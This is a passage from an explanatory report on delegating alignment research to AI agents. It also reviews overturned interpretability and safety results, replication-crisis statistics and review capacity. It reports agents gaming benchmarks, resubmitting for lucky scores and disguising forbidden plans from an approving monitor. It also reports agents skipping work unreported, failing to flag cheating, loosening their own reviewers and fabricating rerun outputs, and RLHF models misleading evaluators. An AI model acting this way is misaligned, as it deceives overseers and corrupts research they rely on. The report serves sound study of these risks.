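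The researchers also had an AI monitor read the record of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.8 check each suspected case of cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4% of the total. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved their code. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheat, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three attempts for the failure it addressed, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

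The 2.4% counts only cheating. It would not include other errors, such as an agent misunderstanding why its method worked or weakening a skill that nobody tested. The researchers rejected methods that damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but they acknowledge that other abilities could have suffered unnoticed. The same model did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it could have the same blind spots in both roles.

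The agents' choice of methods gives some support to the worry that their errors are correlated. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In the April experiment, the agents also soon converged on a few ideas unless the researchers gave each agent a different starting point. Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely agents explored and how well they scored, so this convergence may not lower scores. But if a popular technique had a flaw that the benchmarks didn't detect, nearly every method would have the same flaw.

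In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This setup is closer to the plan of having each AI align its successor. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 optimised against the same Petri audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. The researchers warn that the result does not apply directly to alignment overall.

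Chen and colleagues first released the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The abstract now describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability instead of "preserving" it. The first version also said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the new one refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". These changes all weaken the original claims, and the main text does not explain them.

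### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

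The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Their initial hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The lower-scoring paper contains a mistake that would be dangerous in safety research. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A safety team could make the same mistake by trying six ways of detecting deception in a model, finding none and reporting that the model was not deceptive.

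An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper had already raised many of the human reviewers' objections, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims without rethinking the research. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. It is hard to tell how much credit the stricter reviewer deserves because both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

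The agents caught some of their own mistakes. Five times, a subagent, a helper assigned part of the work by the main agent, invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers and caught the problem each time. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers more impressive. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, although seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected cherry-picked results.

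Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever the result, which may have encouraged them to present a failure as a finding. When the team reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

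Neither reviewer was fooled by the paper they read, which is mildly reassuring. But both had spent months on the exact question they were judging, and a safety team with hundreds of agent reports to read will rarely have a reviewer with that experience for each one.

### What one heavy user saw

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 account for Redwood Research is more worrying. It is one user's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he tends to give them long, difficult tasks that bring out bad behaviour. He expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary software to see much less of it.

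Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper. It often skipped substantial parts of the work without saying so in its report. Another time, he had AIs build a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and in the first version the questions gave away one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, but it pointed the flaw out immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

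In a third case, an error spread from one AI's work to another's. Several AIs had worked in parallel to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked another AI to describe their approaches and merge them. One approach was blatant cheating. The merging AI did not flag this clearly, although it immediately said the approach was cheating when asked, and Greenblatt wasted time refining a mixture that included the cheat.

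Greenblatt found that a separate AI reviewer usually gave a mostly accurate picture. But misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told the reviewers to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. When agents launched their own reviewers, their instructions sometimes made the reviews more lenient. Greenblatt designed prompts and checks for his particular problems, and estimates that they solved one about 80% of the way and a related one about 50%.

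These observations seem to conflict with the honest record-keeping that Kirgis and colleagues found. Some of the difference may come from the newer model, or from the instruction to double-check helpers. The definitions also differ, since Kirgis and colleagues were looking for papers that deceived a reviewer into giving a high score, whereas Greenblatt also counts skipped work and overselling. The two accounts agree that agents stop early. Both of Kirgis's main runs ended with less than half the model budget spent, and one agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

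AI companies publish more systematic figures on cheating in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. One test gives a model tasks it cannot complete honestly, so any apparent success must be cheating. Greenblatt puts the rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 20%, even with clear instructions not to cheat, and says earlier models had similar rates. The 45% that Bowkis and colleagues cite for Opus 4.7 is a default rate, so comparing the two doesn't establish which model is more honest. Neither figure covers Opus 4.8, which did the research in the August study and in Kirgis's main runs. Both figures also come from tasks the model can't complete honestly, and the rate at which it makes mistakes on tasks it can do could be quite different.

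### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Before any of these studies, researchers had evidence that ordinary training could make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly.

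In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often the evaluators were wrong.

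Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. In programming, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

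The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some were partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators thought of. The researchers also tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected flaws other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It did no better than chance on these unintended errors, which fits Wentworth's point that a tool for catching schemers may not catch bad research.

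The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had only minutes, while a research team might have days. In the programming task, the researchers imitated how the students checked code by rewarding the models in training for any program that passed the two simplest tests, so it is not very surprising that the models learned to pass simple tests. The reading task is stronger evidence, because one version used a reward based on general human preferences and still produced the effect.

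Greenblatt suspects that the behaviour he sees in current models has a similar cause, poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. He infers this as an outsider, from how the models behave. Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2024 experiment, later led the weak-to-strong study and co-wrote the August study. Both later studies use measured scores instead of human approval, which Chen and colleagues give as one reason their tasks are comparatively safe to automate. Measured scores remove the incentive to persuade a human grader, but the April agents showed that there are many other ways to game a score.

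### The errors that nobody caught

A researcher, another AI or an answer key caught every mistake reported in these studies, so the reported mistakes can't include any that went undetected.

Chen and colleagues' monitor found 39 cases of cheating, a rate of 2.4%, but the true number depends on what share of cheating the monitor catches. If it catches 90%, it missed about four cases. If it catches half, it missed another 39. If it catches only a tenth, it missed about 350, and the true rate was 24%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad behaviour in its written reasoning, though that wouldn't help it catch honest mistakes.

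Of these studies, only the 2024 experiment measured how many errors its reviewers missed, which was possible only because the researchers already had the right answers. Its reviewers judged reading questions and short programs in a few minutes, so its figures can't be applied to an alignment team that spends a week on a report. No such figure exists for the agents' research, so a low error count could mean either that the agents did good work or that the reviewers missed a lot.

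## Has human alignment research looked like progress and then been overturned?

Researchers have trusted and later overturned several results in alignment, and others in the neighbouring fields it borrows from. They produced the results below without delegating the research to AI agents, so these cases show how easily researchers could already fool themselves.

### Methods that also worked on random networks

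A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's prediction. If a model labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks right, and researchers often judged saliency methods by how their maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested these methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. The maps should have changed, because a randomised network has learned nothing about birds, but the maps from two of the methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same.

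Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from some saliency methods, including Guided BackProp. These maps seem to have mostly shown where the edges were, and people who recognized the outline of a bird took it for an explanation of the model's output. Guided BackProp had been around since 2014, and one team had built it into software for finding shadows in ultrasound scans.

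Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, so Adebayo and colleagues did not refute saliency maps in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case against Guided BackProp too. It reported that the test's result depends on the images. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test.

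Six years after the saliency test, a similar control caused trouble for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by then a popular tool for looking inside language models. At any moment, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, x. An SAE approximates it as a sum of a few pieces:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each z is how strongly that concept is present. Almost all the z's are zero. The early results were exciting. In 2023 researchers found directions in small models that responded to DNA sequences or legal terminology, and others soon scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

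Nobody knows a model's true concepts, so researchers rated SAEs on proxies, such as whether another AI could describe what a direction responds to. Heap and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The directions these SAEs found could get ratings surprisingly close to those of directions from a trained model.

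Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts that the model recalls. These scores slightly overstate how well random directions perform, because the best baseline could still adjust its directions during training. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. With the directions fixed, one SAE design explained only 58% of the variance in the model's state, down from 85%.

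Their test on artificial data is harder to explain away, because they built the data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested SAEs on a practical task: detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the training data. A linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, was nearly perfect, and detectors built from SAE directions did distinctly worse. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, partly because they had helped it find flaws in its own dataset. Korznikov and colleagues also say that they are criticising how people evaluate SAEs, not the whole approach. As of 2026, SAEs still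 look useful for exploring a model, but good scores on the usual tests are not enough to show that they have found the model's true concepts.

### Defences that nobody had attacked hard enough

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Defences against these inputs matter for alignment because a safe system has to behave well on inputs its developers never tried. In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted several papers proposing defences that appeared to defeat standard attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine that were claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on an effect that makes standard attacks fail but leaves the model vulnerable to better ones.

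Researchers then identified five warning signs of gradient obfuscation, and others began to treat the absence of these signs as enough to show that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that the signs do not cover every case, so passing the checklist is only weak evidence that a defence works.

In 2022 Redwood Research overrated one of its own defences. Its researchers trained a filter to reject any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). Injuries stood in for catastrophes, and the team hoped the filter would never miss one. Contractors looked for injuries that got past the filter, the researchers retrained it on those examples, and the contractors tried again. With a special editing tool, the contractors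 took 13 minutes to get an injury past the original filter and 26 minutes to get one past the final version. On ordinary stories, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after this training.

According to the paper's abstract, the training doubled the attackers' time "without affecting in-distribution performance", which sounds like a success. A commenter on Redwood's announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and wondered whether the project had worked. Four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz) gave a more sober account of much the same numbers in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that the training had not reduced the random failure rate, and that a colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to get a blatant case past the filter. In that case, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly,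 and the filter put the chance of an injury at 0.1%.

Ziegler wrote that the announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. But he didn't claim to have shown that the method fails, since poor choices in training could explain the weak results.

### Measures that tracked something else

Safety researchers would like to read what a model knows directly from its internal state, in case the model's answers are dishonest. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a model both "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" and recorded its internal state each time. They then trained a probe to turn the two states into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each text is true. The probe never sees the right answers. Its training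 only minimises this quantity, added up over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when the probe gives one of the two texts a probability of zero. Burns and colleagues argued that few features inside a model other than knowledge would fit this pattern. Their argument was convincing because the probe also scored well on real questions without using labelled answers.

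*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits the pattern equally well. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't, makes both loss terms zero on every question.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested what probes learn in practice. They ended film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many probes learned to detect which word was there, and accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to chance. When the researchers added the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review. A safety team that relied on such a probe might think it was reading the model's knowledge when it was reading the model's prediction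 of what people believe, which would be most misleading where people are wrong.

The original paper also tested a simpler method that ignores the consistency pattern. In May 2023 another researcher, Scott Emmons, pointed out that this method did about 97–98% as well in the paper's own results, so Burns and colleagues had credited the wrong part of their method. The good scores were real, and researchers have since tried to repair the technique, for example in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024).

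Safety benchmarks can lead to the same mistake. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could train a larger model, get a better safety score and present the gain in capability as progress on safety. A higher score doesn't show that safety research caused the improvement, though the score may be accurate and the more capable model may be safer in the way the benchmark measures.

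### Who found the mistakes, and how long it took

| Result | Main fault | Who corrected it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided BackProp | No control, and people judged by eye | A team mostly at Google Brain | About four years |
| Seven adversarial defences | Attacks too weak | Athalye and colleagues | Within months |
| Knowledge probe | Wrong explanation of good scores | Several critics, then a Google DeepMind team | First doubts within a month, proof after a year |
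| Redwood's injury filter | Too positive a reading of accurate numbers | Redwood itself | Four months |
| SAEs | Missing controls and weak baselines | Several groups, including SAE researchers | Over a year to the first random-network results |

The defences were overturned fastest. Athalye and colleagues posted their paper online in February 2018, before ICLR met that spring, and presented it at another conference three months after ICLR, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

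A fairly optimistic reading of this history is that the field made convincing mistakes but also published enough detail for others to check its work, and that most of the decisive tests took little effort or compute. Anyone who works with neural networks can randomise one or add a word to a prompt. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single processor to train each SAE. The people who ran the test usually had not produced the original result, but the process didn't have to be hostile, and Farquhar and colleagues thanked Burns for discussing their work with them.

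On the other hand, the researchers who made these mistakes missed every one of them, and ICLR published both the knowledge probe and the broken defences after peer review. The tests took few resources to run, but somebody had to think of running them. The random-network test had been public for about five years when SAEs became popular, and more than another year passed before Heap and colleagues applied it to them.

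Researchers' incentives may also help explain why the defences were refuted so quickly, since refuting a popular claim is a good way to make a name in academic research. But people with a stake in SAEs did much of the work against them. Smith and colleagues had put a lot of effort into SAEs, and Korznikov and several co-authors had proposed a new SAE design the year before. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that good results had repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong baseline, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their conclusions were substantially more negative than in a post a few months earlier.

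That kind of honesty may not carry over to delegated research. An AI agent working towards a score has little reason to look for a baseline that would undermine its result, unless the task requires it.

These cases don't show how often alignment research is wrong. People remember them because somebody overturned them. For each one there may be dozens of sound results, or dozens of unsound ones that nobody has checked. The "seven out of nine" figure covers only one kind of defence at one conference. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose a sample of results before knowing which ones hold up and then retest them all, as has been done in some other sciences.

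The discovery times in the table are biased too, and are likely to be shorter than the true average. Most alignment research on language models is only a few years old, so an error that takes ten years to find can't be on the list yet.

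## What does the replication crisis show about fields that fill with false findings?

Researchers in psychology, economics and cancer biology have retested whole batches of published results, which alignment researchers have not done. Between 36% and 62% of the positive results held up, depending on the project. Most of the researchers whose results didn't hold up were probably honest, so these fields are a useful comparison for an AI workforce that makes mistakes but isn't scheming.

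### How honest work produces false findings

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, explained the problem with a short formula. Suppose a field tests many hypotheses, some true and some false, and announces a finding whenever a test comes out positive. The share of these findings that are true is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

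R is the number of true hypotheses tested for every false one. α is the chance that a test comes out positive when the hypothesis is false, and researchers usually set it at 5%. β is the chance that a test misses a true hypothesis, so the test's power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting one.

Suppose a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true (R = 0.1). With 80% power, its tests detect 80 of the true ones. With α at 5%, 50 of the 1,000 false ones also test positive. Of the 130 findings the field reports, 80 (about 62%) are true. The other 50 are false even though nobody did anything wrong.

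Ioannidis then added bias, u, the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. If u is 30%, researchers also report 6 of the 20 true hypotheses that their tests missed and 285 of the 950 false ones that their tests had rejected. Of the field's 421 findings, only 86, or about 20%, are now true.

Bias of this kind doesn't require fraud. Anyone analysing a survey has to decide whom to exclude, what to adjust for and which outcome to count, and several choices may be defensible. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gives the example of 29 teams that analysed the same football dataset and disagreed about the size of the effect and whether it was statistically significant. It also describes 73 teams that tested the same hypothesis about social policy and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. A researcher can try reasonable analyses until one supports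 the hypothesis, and sincerely believe the result.

Having many teams test the same hypotheses can do as much damage. Suppose ten independent teams test each of the 1,100 hypotheses without bias, and people hear only about positive results. At least one team will get a positive result for nearly every true hypothesis, but also for about 400 of the false ones, so the PPV is again about 20%.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect. But they found the argument partly circular, because the model allows even good studies to provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same title, that the credibility of findings in his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the type of study. He added that as α and β shrink towards zero, PPV approaches a ceiling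 of 1 − u/(R + u). In the biased field above, that ceiling is 25%, so three quarters of the findings would be false even if the experiments had no statistical errors.

The critics were right that the formula can't establish how many findings are false, since the result depends on the values chosen for R and u. It also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, whereas real effects vary in size.

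### Testing whole batches of results again

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Its 270 contributors used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered those plans publicly. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have replicated, but only 35 did.

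*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) tested whether findings in the most prestigious journals replicate more often. The team repeated 21 experiments published between 2010 and 2015, with samples about five times as large as the originals on average, and 13 replicated. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) had found a similar rate, 11 out of 18.

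Errington, Mathur and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments in preclinical cancer biology, the research that comes before trials on patients, but managed to repeat only 50 (*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, 2021). The companion paper, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for just 4 of the 193. Of the effects the team could assess, 46% replicated when judged by several criteria together.

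The newest large project is SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers and funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers replicated, but the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. Tyner and colleagues also looked at every statistical claim in 200 papers and estimated that 90% were significant, which fits a long-known preference for publishing positive results.

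The table uses one definition throughout: a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

| Field and year of project | Positive results retested | Share that replicated | Typical effect, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 studies | 36% | About half |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% | About half |
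| Preclinical cancer biology, 2021 | 97 effects | 43% | About 15% |
| Social and behavioural sciences, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | About 40% |

There is some evidence that reviewers can spot bad research. Before the 2018 replications, other researchers bet on the outcomes, and the betting markets correctly predicted 18 of the 21, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). In SCORE, the best human forecasts were right 76% to 78% of the time. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE began in 2019, so the result for automated methods may not tell us much about current AI models.

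### What a replication can settle

A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The second study can miss a real effect by chance, contain mistakes, or differ from the first in some way that nobody thought important. It may also be too small to detect the effect if the original study exaggerated the effect's size. The psychology replications had on average a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the reported size. A study with that much power has only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect half as large. So the replication rate in psychology could have been close to 36% even if every effect was real but half its reported size.

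That explanation is probably too generous. The p-values of the failed psychology replications were spread almost evenly, roughly as they would be if no effects existed. The 2018 project used samples large enough to detect effects half the size originally reported, and 8 of 21 experiments still failed to replicate. Camerer and colleagues estimated that the true effects were on average 71% of their reported size, which suggests the original literature contained both false findings and exaggerated true ones.

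A successful replication doesn't prove the original right either. SCORE distinguishes three ways of repeating research. Researchers can reproduce a result by running the same analysis on the same data, test its robustness by trying other reasonable analyses on those data, or replicate it by asking the same question with new data. A finding can pass all three and still be invalid, meaning it doesn't show what researchers think it shows. Errington and colleagues warn that a shared design flaw could invalidate an original experiment and every repetition of it.

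The formula shows how often findings can replicate without being true. In the unbiased field, a second, independent positive result would raise PPV from 62% to 96%. If the biased field's problem is faulty measurement, and the measure gives a positive result for three hypotheses in ten whether or not they are true, the field produces the same 421 findings as before, 86 of them true. If researchers then repeat every study with new data but the same measures, about 89% of the findings will replicate, but only 20% of those will be true. With sound measures, only about a fifth of the findings would replicate, but 80% of those would be true. A high replication rate is therefore weak evidence that findings are true when there is good reason to doubt the measures, as there is in alignment.

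### What carries over to research by AI agents

Agents make it easy to test unlikely hypotheses. If a field starts testing one true hypothesis for every hundred false ones, instead of one for every ten, PPV falls from 62% to 14% even without bias. Agents can also collect more data and demand stronger evidence. Lowering α to 0.1% while keeping the same power raises PPV to 89%. But if u is 30%, PPV in this field cannot exceed about 3%, so more computing power can reduce errors due to chance without doing much about bias.

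Flexible analysis is also a problem in automated research. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The instructions asked for rigorous analysis but didn't specify a result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

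The two camps of agents got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. Yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and 78% of a sample of 40 got a pass from a majority of the human experts. Like a journal's readers, the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 analyses the agent had left out. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

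The experiment may overstate the problem, because nobody would deliberately give an alignment agent a biased belief. But agents can pick up what their users want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff compare versions of a product. In several sessions, an agent suggested improving the result by dropping days with unfavourable readings. Even if an agent isn't influenced by its users, a team could rerun it until it gives the result they want. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that independent runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions about a hypothesis.

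The analogy is weaker when the result a developer wants is negative, such as finding no sign that a model is deceptive. Ioannidis's formula covers positive findings, and the large replication projects mostly retested those. In cancer biology, 12 of the 15 null results with numerical data replicated, but that doesn't establish that they were correct, because a weak test that misses an effect once will probably miss it again. A developer hoping for a null result therefore has less incentive to make the test powerful.

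### What agents make easier

Much of the trouble in the older sciences was that other people could not repeat the work. SCORE's researchers could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They precisely reproduced 77% of papers when they had the data and code, but only 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. An alignment experiment that runs entirely on computers can come with its data, code and a complete log, and another team can often rerun it cheaply.

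Agents can do some of the rerunning. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code got 93% of reproduction tasks right. But when prompts nudged agents towards confirming the published result, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex stopped reporting that an analysis was impossible to complete, and used numbers from the paper to make up plausible outputs. A developer would need to check that a reported rerun had happened.

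Logs help with selective reporting because they show the analyses that an agent tried and dropped. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying the agent on many subsamples of the data to estimate how strongly it favours analyses that look good, then correcting the statistics accordingly. This can't be done with a human researcher. The paper also warns against relying on an agent's own caution, which offers no statistical guarantee.

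None of this corrects a faulty measure. In the earlier example, where the model recognised an honesty test as an evaluation, a complete log would contain nothing suspicious and an exact rerun would give 99% again.

### How long psychology took to correct itself

An optimist can reply that psychology discovered its own problem and acted on it. Of 33 journals in social and personality psychology, none had a policy promoting transparency in 2013, and 24 did by 2018. Over roughly the same period, 125 journals, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences, began offering to review studies before the results were known. Researchers also registered their plans in advance more often.

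Psychologists debated similar concerns in the 1960s, about half a century before widespread action. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* attributes the rapid reform to a series of events in the 2010s, including a paper that reported evidence of people sensing the future and Diederik Stapel's admission that he had fabricated data.

It is not yet clear how well the reforms worked. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates between papers from 2009 and papers from 2018, though many of the reforms came too late to affect those papers. The Center for Open Science thinks newer research might be more repeatable, but SCORE did not test any newer papers.

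The Open Science Collaboration published its results in 2015, seven years after the 2008 psychology papers it retested. At that pace, researchers would learn how much of the alignment work of 2026 holds up in 2033, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher five years before then. Agents could speed up the retesting, which took psychologists about three years. They would do less to shorten the decades-long delay before it, when psychologists had reasons to doubt their methods but had not yet organised a large-scale check.

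## How much automated research can humans review?

Retesting a field's results takes years, so a developer in a hurry will mostly rely on people reading the agents' reports before anyone acts on them. Suppose a safety team can spend 100 hours a month on review and each report takes two hours, so the team can read 50 a month. If agents raise output to 500 reports a month, the team can either read a tenth of them properly or spend 12 minutes on each.

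Reviewers would find about as many errors by reading 50 of the 500 reports in full as by skimming all of them. Suppose every report contains one serious error, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding it in two hours. Reviewers who spend two hours on each of 50 reports would find about 15 errors. If every minute of reading is equally likely to turn up the error, a reviewer has a 3.5% chance of finding it in 12 minutes, and reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each of the 500 reports would find 17 or 18. Either way, more than 480 errors get through, compared with 35 when there were only 50 reports. In practice the short reviews would probably do worse, because a reviewer may need 12 minutes just to work out what the experiment was.

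### What happened at one software company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that experienced something similar with code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

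The number of changes at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, which, given the growth in volume, means that the number no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. AI review bots made up the difference, with their coverage rising from about 19% to 84%.

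The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, because these measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

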